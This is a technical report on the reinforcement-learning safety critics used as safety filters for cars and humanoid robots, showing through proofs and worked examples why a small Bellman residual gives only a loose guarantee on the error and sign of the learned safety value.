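# What a small Bellman residual implies about the error of a learned safety value

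## The safety value and the equation it is trained on

A safety critic is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the current state of a machine and returns one number. The number should be positive if some control strategy can keep the machine from ever failing, and negative if none can. Robots and experimental cars use safety critics as a last check on another controller. That controller's commands go through until the number drops below a threshold, and then a cautious backup takes over.

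Engineers train safety critics by reinforcement learning, which uses recorded or simulated experience instead of a worked-out model of the machine. Training reduces the Bellman residual, the mismatch between the critic and a one-step update computed from the critic itself. A small residual means that the critic is nearly consistent from one moment to the next. It does not by itself mean that the critic is close to the true safety value or, most importantly, that its sign is right. How the residual relates to the critic's error depends on the equation behind the update.

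### A car in front of a wall

At each time step, the system is in a state s, a controller picks an action a, and the system moves to the next state f(s, a). The dynamics are deterministic throughout this report. The failure set contains all states that count as failures, such as a collision or a fall. The safety margin l(s) is a bounded function that is negative exactly on the failure set. The signed distance to the failure set, clipped at some maximum value, always works as a safety margin, as Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) note in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

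A car is x metres from a wall and moving towards it at v m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². The margin is x, clipped at ±50 metres. For simplicity, the wall is a line across the road that the car can overshoot, so x can be negative, and the car cannot reverse. The car needs at least v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. At that speed, it can stop 5 metres before the line if it starts braking 30 metres away. If it is only 20 metres away, it will go at least 5 metres past the line, so a crash is already unavoidable even though the margin is still +20.

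The margin alone is therefore a poor guide. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of methods that judge a driving situation by its present distances. Their margin combines clearance from the obstacle with chassis stability, because a car that swerves past an obstacle on a slippery road can still spin.

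The undiscounted safety value V_1 looks ahead. For each possible course of control, find the moment at which the margin is lowest; V_1(s) is the largest such worst-moment margin that any control can secure over all future time:

V_1(s) = max over controls of min over t ≥ 0 of l(s_t).

Ignoring clipping, V_1 = x − v²/16 for the car, which gives +5 in the first case and −5 in the second. If V_1(s) is positive, some control keeps the margin above zero forever. If it is negative, every control lets the margin go below zero at some point, and the system is, in the words of *When World Models Lie* (2026), "doomed to fail despite the best efforts". The size of the value can help decide, for instance, how early to start a recovery manoeuvre, but the sign determines which states a controller may enter. An estimate 3 metres too high does little harm where the true value is +40, but where the true value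 is −2, the same error makes the estimate positive and an unsafe state look safe.

V_1 satisfies a recursion. On the best course of control, the worst moment is either now or later, and later means from the next state onwards:

V_1(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V_1(f(s, a)) }.

For example, suppose the car starts at 30 metres, moving at 20 metres per second, and one time step lasts half a second. Full braking leaves the car at 21 metres, moving at 16 metres per second, where V_1 = 21 − 16 = 5. Coasting leaves it at 20 metres, still moving at 20 metres per second, where V_1 = −5 and failure is unavoidable. The maximum over actions therefore selects braking, and the value at the start is min{30, 5} = 5.

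### Where the discount comes from

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis is the branch of control theory that computes V_1. Its classical solvers store the value on a grid of states, so the memory and computation they need grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six variables, while a humanoid robot has dozens.

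Reinforcement learning can handle systems of that size, but its convergence theory relies on the update being a contraction, which means that each application brings any two candidate functions closer together by a fixed factor. The undiscounted recursion is not a contraction. It can have several solutions, and Akametalu and colleagues point out that repeated updating reaches the right one only from a particular starting function.

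Their remedy was to discount the future. In an ordinary sum of rewards, discounting shrinks distant rewards towards zero. With a minimum over time that would be wrong, since shrinking a distant positive margin towards zero makes it more likely to be the minimum and so gives it more weight. They therefore pulled distant margins up towards the largest possible margin, where a minimum ignores them. The work circulated in 2018, and Akametalu and colleagues published the journal version only in 2024. By then Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, had carried the idea over to reinforcement learning with a somewhat different formula, and theirs is the one that most learned safety critics use. Written for a function V of the state, the discounted safety Bellman operator is

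B[V](s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1. B takes one function and returns another, its one-step update. The discounted safety value V_γ is the function that the update leaves unchanged, V_γ = B[V_γ]. It approaches V_1 as γ approaches 1, though for any smaller γ the two generally differ.

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends at the current step, which has probability 1 − γ, the score is the current margin. If it continues, the score is the worse of the current margin and the best score still achievable.

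That reading holds for a single step, but V_γ can differ from the expected worst margin of an episode that ends at random, because the operator averages over the later endings before it takes the minimum. Suppose the margins along the only possible path are 1, 3, −1 and then −1 forever, with γ = 0.5. Working backwards, V_γ is −1 at the third state, 0.5·3 + 0.5·(−1) = 1 at the second and 0.5·1 + 0.5·min{1, 1} = 1 at the first. The episode ends before reaching the third state with probability 0.75, so its expected worst margin is 0.75·1 + 0.25·(−1) = 0.5.

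### Why the update converges

The proof needs two facts about ordinary numbers. Capping two numbers at the same ceiling c never pushes them further apart:

|min{c, x} − min{c, y}| ≤ |x − y|.

If both numbers lie below the ceiling, nothing changes. If both lie above it, the difference vanishes, and if the ceiling falls between them, the larger number comes down towards the smaller. Taking the best of several options is just as harmless:

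|max over a of x_a − max over a of y_a| ≤ max over a of |x_a − y_a|.

To see this, suppose the x side has the larger maximum and reaches it at action a′. The y side's maximum is at least y_a′, so the two maxima differ by at most x_a′ − y_a′.

Now take any two bounded functions V and W, and write ‖V − W‖ for their distance in the sup norm, the largest absolute difference over all states. The term (1 − γ) l(s) is the same in both updates and cancels, so

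|B[V](s) − B[W](s)| = γ |min{ l(s), max V(f(s, a)) } − min{ l(s), max W(f(s, a)) }|
≤ γ |max V(f(s, a)) − max W(f(s, a))|
≤ γ max |V(f(s, a)) − W(f(s, a))|
≤ γ ‖V − W‖,

where every maximum runs over actions. This holds at every state, so ‖B[V] − B[W]‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖. The argument is standard: Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, use the same two inequalities on a continuous-time relative of B, and Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove the contraction for the safety value of a fixed policy.

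The operator is also monotone, meaning that if V(s) ≤ W(s) at every state, then B[V] ≤ B[W] at every state. The best next value under V is no larger than under W, and capping both at l(s), multiplying by γ and adding the same term to both keeps that order.

B has exactly one fixed point, V_γ. The distance d between any two fixed points must satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0, so there can't be more than one. One exists because applying B repeatedly to any bounded function shrinks the gap between successive functions by at least the factor γ each time, so the sequence converges, and its limit is V_γ. After k rounds, the distance to V_γ is at most γ^k times the initial distance. This guarantees a tenfold reduction in 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, 230 at 0.99, and about 2,300 at 0.999.

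### A value in the units of the margin

Suppose the margin always lies between −50 and 50 metres. If V also lies in that range, then so do min{ l(s), max V(f(s, a)) } and B[V](s), which is a weighted average of that minimum and l(s). Updates therefore keep V in the range, so V_γ lies in it for every γ. V_γ(s) also never exceeds the present margin l(s), because neither term in the average does.

When a value is a discounted sum of rewards, its range can grow as γ approaches 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter with a reward of 1 per step for staying in the safe set and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for leaving it. The resulting value can be anywhere from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ), which is ±100 at γ = 0.99 and ±1,000 at γ = 0.999. The car's V_γ, by contrast, stays between −50 and 50 metres at every γ, so a given error can always be compared with the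 same range.

### Fitting a network to the equation

Computing B requires the value of the next state under every action, which a learning system cannot compute without a model of the dynamics. So most implementations train a critic Q(s, a) that scores a state-action pair, and take the largest score over actions as the state's value. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a typical recipe in *FAITH*, a safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. The recipe is as follows, with the sign flipped so that positive means safe.

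The robot's experience goes into a large store of transitions, each with a state s, an action a, the margin l(s) and the next state s′. For each transition drawn from the store, the algorithm computes a target

y = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), Q̄(s′, μ(s′)) }.

Here Q̄ is the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the target from changing abruptly during training. The function μ is the backup actor, a second network that learns to output the action with the highest score. It replaces the maximum over actions, because searching for that maximum would take too much computation when an action has many components. A gradient step then reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y, and the process repeats. When there are only a few possible actions, no actor is needed, so Hsu and colleagues compare the actions directly, using one network to choose the next action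 and another to score it.

Many implementations also raise γ during training, starting low for stability and ending near 1 for accuracy. Kim and Kim raise the discount per time step from about 0.905 to 0.9999.

The convergence proof does not apply to neural networks because it assumes an exact update at every state. A network fits noisy targets at the states in its data and extrapolates to the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the sign of their critic as a practical estimate rather than a certificate. Results from Hsu and colleagues support this caution. They trained critics for a harder task, in which the system must also reach a target, and checked the predictions by running the learned policy. On a simulated car with three state variables, 6.6% of predicted successes ended in failure in one configuration and 7.9% in another. On a lunar lander with six state variables, 20% did.

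### Where these critics run

Fisac and colleagues tested their method in 2019 on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The learned critics of 2025 and 2026 run on real machines, often from camera images. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura (2025) learns the safety value inside a world model, a network that predicts how compressed camera images will change as the robot acts. The method can therefore cover failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The margin is then a learned classifier, whose errors a Bellman residual does not measure.

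Humanoid robots have become a common test. Zhang and colleagues report a 99.95% safety rate for a simulated humanoid walking while avoiding protected regions, and also demonstrate the controller on a physical Unitree G1. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that steers a real G1 around a bin. The filter uses a camera, a laser scanner or both, and runs on a separate graphics card. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) learn safety values for balance and collision avoidance on the same robot. They argue that one-step targets propagate information about a distant failure backwards too slowly, and replace them with targets that span many steps.

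The undiscounted recursion has also travelled outside robotics: *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses it to design guardrails for generative AI agents.

### Signs

Much of this literature uses the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues all measure harm instead of margin, so that a positive value means danger, the controller minimises, and the recursion has a maximum where B has a minimum. Nothing of substance changes. If h = −l and U = −V, then

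max{ h(s), min over a of U(f(s, a)) } = −min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

and every statement about one version becomes a statement about the other by flipping signs and inequalities.

Below, positive values always mean safe, even where the original paper uses the opposite sign. The learned critic is V̂. Its residual is V̂ − B[V̂], where B[V̂] is its one-step update, and its value error is V̂ − V_γ, where V_γ is the true discounted value. A positive residual is optimistic because the critic's value for the state is higher than its one-step update. A positive value error is also optimistic, and it is the dangerous kind because V̂ can then be positive where V_γ is negative.

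## Training loss, Bellman residual and value error are different quantities

A safety critic's training loss measures how far its predictions are from targets computed with an older copy of the critic on a finite set of recorded transitions. The loss therefore differs from both the Bellman residual and the value error, and it can be low even when the residual is larger and the value error is much larger.

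### Four errors for a parked car

Like the Bellman residual and the value error, the sampled temporal-difference (TD) error and the fitting error are each the critic's value minus another quantity. The TD error subtracts a target computed from one recorded transition and the current critic. The fitting error subtracts the update of the previous critic. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) defines the fitting error this way for ordinary rewards.

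A car is parked 10 metres from the wall. Its state never changes, so its margin stays at 10 and V_γ is 10 for every γ. If γ = 0.99 and the target network gives this state the value 0, the target is 0.01·10 + 0.99·min{10, 0} = 0.1, and the critic learns to output exactly 0.1. Applying the Bellman update to the critic's own output then gives 0.01·10 + 0.99·min{10, 0.1} = 0.199.

| Quantity | Subtracted from the critic's value | Parked car |
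|---|---|---|
| Fitting error | update of the previous critic | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| TD error | target from one transition and the current critic | 0.1 − 0.199 = −0.099 |
| Bellman residual | update of the current critic | 0.1 − 0.199 = −0.099 |
| Value error | V_γ | 0.1 − 10 = −9.9 |

The fit is perfect, but the critic's value is 9.9 metres too low. Even if every later fit is also perfect, halving the initial error takes 69 rounds.

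The fitting error and the residual differ because the target network lags behind. If V̄ is the target network, then

V̂ − B[V̂] = (V̂ − B[V̄]) + (B[V̄] − B[V̂]),

and by the contraction property the last bracket is at most γ‖V̂ − V̄‖ in size. The two quantities therefore agree once the critic stops changing. A critic that changes slowly may still have far to go, however: the one in the example moved by only 0.1 in a round that left it 9.9 from the true value.

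### Random transitions

In a deterministic system, each state-action pair has a single successor, so the TD error of a transition equals the residual of Q at that pair if the target uses the current critic and the exact maximum over actions. If V̂(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over actions a, then in absolute value the residual of V̂ at s is at most the largest residual of Q over the actions there. Recorded data often contain only one action per state, so the loss does not measure the residuals for the other actions.

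When transitions are random, the expected squared TD error no longer equals the squared Bellman residual. For ordinary rewards, the TD error itself still equals the residual on average, as a lemma in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) splits the expected squared TD error into the squared residual and the variance of the target. That variance depends on the critic, so minimising the sum favours critics whose values differ little between the possible next states. An unbiased estimate of the squared residual needs two independent next states from the same starting point, which usually requires a simulator. This double-sampling problem disappears in deterministic environments because repeated samples are identical, as *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes.

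The minimum in the safety update adds another bias. Rao and colleagues average over the next states inside the minimum. Suppose the margin is 10 and the next state's value is either 0 or 30, with equal probability. The average is 15, so the minimum is 10. Targets computed from single samples are either 0 or 10, which average 5. Single-sample targets are thus too low on average, and so too cautious, whenever the margin lies between possible next values. But the convergence proof of Rao and colleagues assumes unbiased targets.

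### Whose value the critic learns

The exact maximum over actions is also hard to compute on a robot. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) evaluates K candidate actions, one from the current policy and the rest random perturbations of it, and keeps the best. For a given critic, this can only underestimate the maximum, in the sign convention used here. Li and colleagues note that the learned critic is not necessarily cautious as a result, because its training targets use the same approximation. On a simulated quadrotor, raising K from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but worsened tracking.

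When an actor network μ supplies the action instead, as in the recipe of Zhang and colleagues, the target belongs to a different operator:

B^μ[V](s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), V(f(s, μ(s))) }.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the undiscounted recursion to arbitrary policies in this way and called the result the self-consistency condition. The extension was needed because a policy that solves the original recursion pursues only safety, while the method required the safety value of a policy that also performs a task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) and *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) define discounted operators for both a given policy and the optimum.

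The policy operator B^μ is a contraction for the same reason B is. Its only fixed point, V_γ^μ, is the discounted safety value of following μ forever. The distance from V̂ to V_γ^μ is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the size of the policy residual V̂ − B^μ[V̂]. This residual does not bound the distance from V̂ to V_γ.

V_γ^μ is never higher than V_γ. Since μ(s) is one of the actions in the maximum, B^μ[V] ≤ B[V] for every function V, and so

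V_γ^μ = B^μ[V_γ^μ] ≤ B[V_γ^μ].

B is monotone, so applying it repeatedly to both sides gives a sequence that never decreases. The sequence starts at V_γ^μ and converges to V_γ.

A critic with zero policy residual everywhere can therefore differ from V_γ only by being too low. For example, if the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and the actor always coasts, the actor's own value at γ = 0.99 is about −46 metres. A critic that outputs this value has no policy residual there, but it wrongly rates the state as unsafe, since full braking would stop the car 5 metres before the line. If the same actor is the backup controller, its own value is arguably more useful than V_γ, because that controller will take over. But the actor keeps changing during training, and a residual computed for one actor does not bound the error for the next.

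### How value errors cancel

Deterministic dynamics, an exact maximum and an up-to-date target still don't make the residual equal to the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied the difference for ordinary discounted sums of rewards under a fixed policy. The one-step update there is r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward and a′ is the policy's next action. The true value Q^π equals its own update, so subtracting that equation from the definition of the residual gives, for deterministic transitions,

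e(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ Δ(s′, a′).

When transitions are random, the last term is an average over next states and actions. The residual is the difference between value errors on successive states, so similar errors nearly cancel.

Fujimoto and colleagues compare two critics whose absolute value error is 1 everywhere. One equals the true value plus 1, so its residual is 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The other is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low at each state-action pair, and its average absolute residual is about 1. A constant offset of 100 would also give a residual of 1. By scaling such examples, Fujimoto and colleagues show that for any margin C, one critic can have a value error more than C larger than another's at every state-action pair and still have an expected residual more than C smaller.

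Applying the identity again at each later step along the policy's path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on gives

Δ(s₀) = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Residuals of one sign build up, while residuals of alternating sign largely cancel. Taking absolute values and averaging gives bounds in both directions:

average |e| / (1 + γ) ≤ average |Δ| ≤ average |e| / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, an average residual of 1 can occur with any average value error from about 0.5 to 100. The error is 100 when the learned value is off by the same amount in every state. It is about 0.5 when two states lead to each other and have errors of about +0.5 and −0.5.

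These bounds hold if the average is over a distribution that one step of the policy leaves unchanged. Fujimoto and colleagues state them for the distribution of discounted visits from the starting states, where they can fail. If a path never repeats a state and has a residual only at its thousandth state, the discounted average value error is 1,000 times the average residual, ten times what the upper bound allows at γ = 0.99. Both bounds always hold for the largest absolute value error and the largest absolute residual over all states.

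### Missing transitions

All of this assumes that the residual is measured at every relevant state. Suppose state s₀ leads to s₁, every reward is 0, and the data contain only this transition. The true values are 0. A critic with Q(s₀) = C and Q(s₁) = C/γ has a residual of C − γ·C/γ = 0 on the data, but its value error at s₀ is C, which can be any number. Conversely, a critic with Q(s₀) = 0 and Q(s₁) = −C/γ has a residual of C but no value error at s₀. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a critic can have zero residual on the data and an arbitrarily large value error whenever the policy can lead from the data to a state-action pair missing from the data.

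*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small engine-replacement example with four state-action pairs. One pair is missing from the data, and the critic overestimates its value by 10. Solving the Bellman equations for the other three pairs leaves a residual of about 2·10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error, but their value errors are still between 7.4 and 9.0.

### The experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues

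Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on five simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. They trained an expert policy for 3 million steps, froze it, and trained critics to estimate its value from 1 million recorded transitions at γ = 0.99. Because the simulator is deterministic, double sampling cannot be the explanation, and they could compute the true value almost exactly by resetting the robot to a state-action pair and running the policy for 1,000 steps.

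Direct residual minimisation reduces the squared residual by changing the critic's values on both sides of the Bellman equation. Most safety critics use fitted evaluation, which holds the target fixed during each gradient step. Monte Carlo training fits the critic to the returns the policy collected, without using the equation.

On data from the expert, direct minimisation generally reached the lowest residuals but also tended to have the largest value errors. To rule out missing data as the cause, Fujimoto and colleagues repeated the comparison on a single complete trajectory of 1,000 transitions. On HalfCheetah, direct minimisation had an average absolute residual of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.4. The figures were 0.76 and 8.9 for fitted evaluation, and 2.76 and 2.75 for Monte Carlo. Direct minimisation had a small residual despite its large value error because its errors were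 similar from one state to the next.

They then made the data less like the expert's behaviour. At noise level 0.1, for example, the robot took a random action 10% of the time and a slightly perturbed expert action otherwise. The table gives the mean squared residual and then the mean absolute value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Task and data | Direct minimisation | Fitted evaluation |
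|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 0.96; 0.03 | 38.96; 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09; 0.50 | 144.04; 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert data | 1.11; 0.06 | 45.58; 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53; 0.69 | 137.83; 0.03 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07; 0.63 | 483.69; 0.10 |

On Humanoid with noise 0.5, direct minimisation had a residual almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted evaluation but a value error six times larger. Fitted evaluation was more accurate on every noisy data set, but it diverged in several HalfCheetah runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, which the averages omit.

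The residual was still informative in one setting. For critics trained by directly minimising the residual and tested on expert data, its correlation with value error was between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the robot. On data with noise 0.1, the correlations for the same method ranged from −0.46 to −0.83, so a lower residual tended to go with a larger value error.

The loss of fitted evaluation, which is closest to the loss reported in safety-critic training, was no better a guide to value error. Their correlation on the noisy data ranged from −0.90 on Walker2d to 0.84 on Hopper, even after Fujimoto and colleagues had removed the 30% of critics with the largest residuals. They attribute the accuracy of fitted evaluation to its frozen target, which forces the prediction to move, whereas minimising the Bellman residual directly can shift the target to meet the prediction.

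### Confirmations, limits and partial remedies

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also repeats the comparison on a model in which an agent decides how much capital to carry into the next period. The 2,000 transitions in the data cover only 11 of 4,795 possible state-action pairs. Direct minimisation gave a mean squared residual of 0.00014 on the data, about 1,500 times lower than the 0.209 from fitted evaluation. The average value errors over all pairs were 7.38 and 7.31 respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs. The result shows that a tiny residual need not mean an accurate critic, and that a frozen target does not make up for missing data. This test is closer to safety critics in one respect, because its update takes a maximum over actions.

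Several newer methods measure something other than the squared residual. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) describes the weak relationship between residual and value error as well known. It replaces the squared residual with averages of the residual under different weights, which avoids double sampling. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects the average residual among states with the same predicted value. This correction cannot separate a safe state from an unsafe one if the critic gives both the same value, because it depends only on that value.

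*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) adds a second model to predict the critic's error. This model estimates the value error when trained on complete returns and the Bellman residual when trained on one-step targets. With one-step targets, the error bound gains a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and another that depends on how well the data cover the states visited later.

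*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) proposes estimating each candidate critic's update by regression on 80% of the trajectories and comparing candidates on the other 20%. This deals with noisy targets but cannot supply transitions missing from the dataset.

Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, use a residual computed after grouping similar state-action pairs as a usable stand-in for the value error. Their guarantee requires every action to be reasonably common in the data. It also requires the probability of each transition to be at most C times the next state's probability in the data, for some fixed C. In a deterministic system each transition has probability 1, so every possible next state must make up at least 1/C of the data. There can be at most C such states, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot moving through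 a continuum of positions and speeds.

### What carries over to the safety update

For a fixed policy, the safety version of Fujimoto and colleagues' identity is

e(s) = Δ(s) − γκ Δ(s′), with κ between 0 and 1,

where e and Δ now compare V̂ with B^μ[V̂] and V_γ^μ. The factor κ comes from the minimum, which can shrink the difference between two next values but not enlarge or reverse it. If both the critic's value and the true value of the next state lie below the present margin, κ is 1 and errors cancel as they do with rewards. If both lie above the margin, κ is 0 and the residual is exactly the value error. Cancellation therefore remains possible wherever a future danger determines the value, as it does for a car approaching a wall.

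The average bounds also hold for a fixed policy. Since κ is at most 1, |Δ(s)| ≤ |e(s)| + γ|Δ(s′)| and |e(s)| ≤ |Δ(s)| + γ|Δ(s′)|. Averaging over a distribution that the policy leaves unchanged gives the same factors, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 + γ). With a maximum over actions, the critic and the true value may be maximized at different next states, so averaging along one policy's path is no longer enough.

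Missing transitions can also hide errors in a safety value, though the overestimate is bounded. A car 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second will crash even if the policy brakes fully. After half a second of braking, it is 11 metres away at 16 metres per second. If the data end there, nothing constrains the critic's value for that state, so it could be +6. The update at the start is then 0.01·20 + 0.99·6 = 6.14, and a critic with that value there has zero residual on the data. The true discounted value is about −4.5, so the error is about 10.6, enough to make an unsafe state look safe. With rewards, the error could have been arbitrarily large, but here a critic with zero residual cannot assign the starting state a value above its current margin of 20.

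The experimental numbers from Fujimoto and colleagues do not transfer as easily to safety values, because they measured the size of errors in reward sums, not the sign of a safety value, and their updates contain no minimum. On small systems, the error of a learned safety value can be measured directly. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) compares learned values for two low-dimensional systems with numerical reference solutions and finds small errors across the state space.

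Larger systems usually lack such a reference. Li and colleagues prove that a known bound on the critic's value error would give a safe threshold, but they assume the bound and say it is hard to know when one holds. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) adds that the errors of a learned safety value have no preferred sign, so rare arrangements of obstacles can produce false-safe states without warning.

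## The worst-case bound and its factor 1/(1−γ)

If the residual e = V̂ − B[V̂] is small at every state, the contraction property of B bounds the value error Δ = V̂ − V_γ, but the bound loosens quickly as γ approaches 1.

### Proof in both directions

Suppose |e(s)| ≤ ε at every state. The update leaves V_γ unchanged, so

V̂ − V_γ = (V̂ − B[V̂]) + (B[V̂] − B[V_γ]).

The residual V̂ − B[V̂] is at most ε in size, and by contraction B[V̂] − B[V_γ] is at most γ‖Δ‖. Therefore

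‖Δ‖ ≤ ε + γ‖Δ‖.

Both functions are bounded, so ‖Δ‖ is finite and we may subtract γ‖Δ‖ from both sides:

‖Δ‖ ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The factor equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, the same total weight that the residuals along a path carry for ordinary rewards.

The same identity also gives a lower limit. Solving it for the residual gives e = Δ − (B[V̂] − B[V_γ]), so ‖e‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ + γ‖Δ‖, and altogether

‖e‖ / (1 + γ) ≤ ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖e‖ / (1 − γ).

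Akametalu and colleagues quote the upper bound as a classical fact about contractions. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same steps for a related value function.

The lower bound needs the residual at only one state. If that residual is 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the critic is wrong by at least 0.25 either at that state or at one its actions lead to. The upper bound needs the residual at every state, or at every state in a smaller region that no action can take the system out of within one step, which is the condition Solanki and colleagues impose. A stretch of road doesn't meet this condition, since the car can drive off the end.

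The bound still holds with an adversary. Rao and colleagues let a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, respond to each action in the worst possible way, and their operator still contracts by γ when the controller and disturbance policies are fixed. They lose this guarantee when the controller depends on another critic that is still being trained. A tiny change in that critic can switch the preferred action and so change the whole safety operator, which means they can no longer show that the combined update is a contraction. They instead train the two critics at different speeds.

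### States where the bound is exact

Take a state that leads only to itself, with margin L, like the parked car. Its true value is L. If the critic's value there is some c below L, the update is (1 − γ)L + γc, and so

residual = c − (1 − γ)L − γc = (1 − γ)(c − L), while value error = c − L.

The error is exactly 1/(1 − γ) times the residual, so no proof that uses only the contraction factor and the largest residual can give a tighter bound. The parked car's value error of −9.9 and residual of −0.099 at γ = 0.99 have this ratio. If c is instead above L, the minimum caps the update at L and the residual equals the whole error, which suggests that optimistic and pessimistic errors behave differently.

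The constant offset of Fujimoto and colleagues attains the upper bound in any system with ordinary rewards, but it may not with safety values. Suppose the margin is 5 and the best next state has a true value of 10, so the current state's true value is 5. A critic that is 2 too low everywhere gives the current state 3 and the next state 8. The minimum of the margin and the next state's value is still 5, so the residual is 3 − 5 = −2, equal to the full error.

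The lower limit is also exact, again for two states that lead to each other and have opposite errors. If both states have margin L and their errors are +d and −d, the update at the state with error +d is L − γd, so the residual there is (1 + γ)d.

### A margin between −1 and 1

If the margin is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the true value and the output of any sensible critic also lie in that range, so no error can exceed 2.

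| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Error bound if ε = 0.01 | Residual needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 2 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.00001 |

For a residual of 0.01, the worst-case bound on the error is 0.01/(1−γ). The error cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once γ reaches 0.995. At γ = 0.9999 the bound is 100, even though a residual of 0.01 is only half a percent of the range and seems to indicate a well-trained network.

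The bound becomes uninformative sooner when we use it to determine the sign of V_γ(s). To conclude that V_γ(s) is positive, we need V̂(s) to exceed the error bound. With a residual of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. No state has a critic value above 1, so the bound doesn't determine the sign of V_γ at any state.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is not just an artefact of a crude proof. A critic that has learned nothing about the system and outputs −1 everywhere, marking every state unsafe, has residual −(1 − γ)(1 + l(s)), which is at most 2(1 − γ) in size. At γ = 0.9999 that limit is 0.0002, one fiftieth of the 0.01 in the table.

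A controller that acts on the critic can lose up to twice as much. Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, cites a 1993 result of Williams and Baird for ordinary rewards: a controller that always takes the action that looks best under a value estimate falls short of the optimum by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The result carries over to safety. Let π be that controller. It picks the maximising action, so B^π[V̂] = B[V̂], and

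V_γ − V_γ^π = (B[V_γ] − B[V̂]) + (B^π[V̂] − B^π[V_γ^π]).

The critic is within ε/(1 − γ) of V_γ. It is also within ε/(1 − γ) of V_γ^π, because its Bellman residual is the same under both operators. Since both operators are contractions, applying them multiplies each of these bounds by γ. Adding the results shows that V_γ and V_γ^π differ by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1.98, which is nearly the whole range of the value function.

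Errors are often much smaller than the worst case. Akametalu and colleagues computed a safety value on a grid for a point mass with limited acceleration, and stopped when an update changed no grid value by more than 0.001. With their discount rate of 0.1 and any time step up to 1, the worst-case bound on the error is at least about 0.01. Two runs from different starting functions ended 0.0003 apart. However, updating every grid point exactly is an easier setting than fitting a network to samples, and agreement between two runs is only indirect evidence that both are right.

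They also propose using the bound to choose a starting function when the model of the system changes. They apply one update to the old value and one to the margin, then start from whichever has the smaller bound. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for both, this is the one with the smaller residual. A poor choice adds some computing time, because the iteration converges from any start. It would do more harm if someone used the same rule to choose between two finished critics, since no further iteration would correct the error.

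### Zero residual without a discount

At γ = 1 the factor is infinite, and the undiscounted equation shows why no finite one could replace it. Let c be any constant below the smallest margin. Then

min{ l(s), max over a of c } = c

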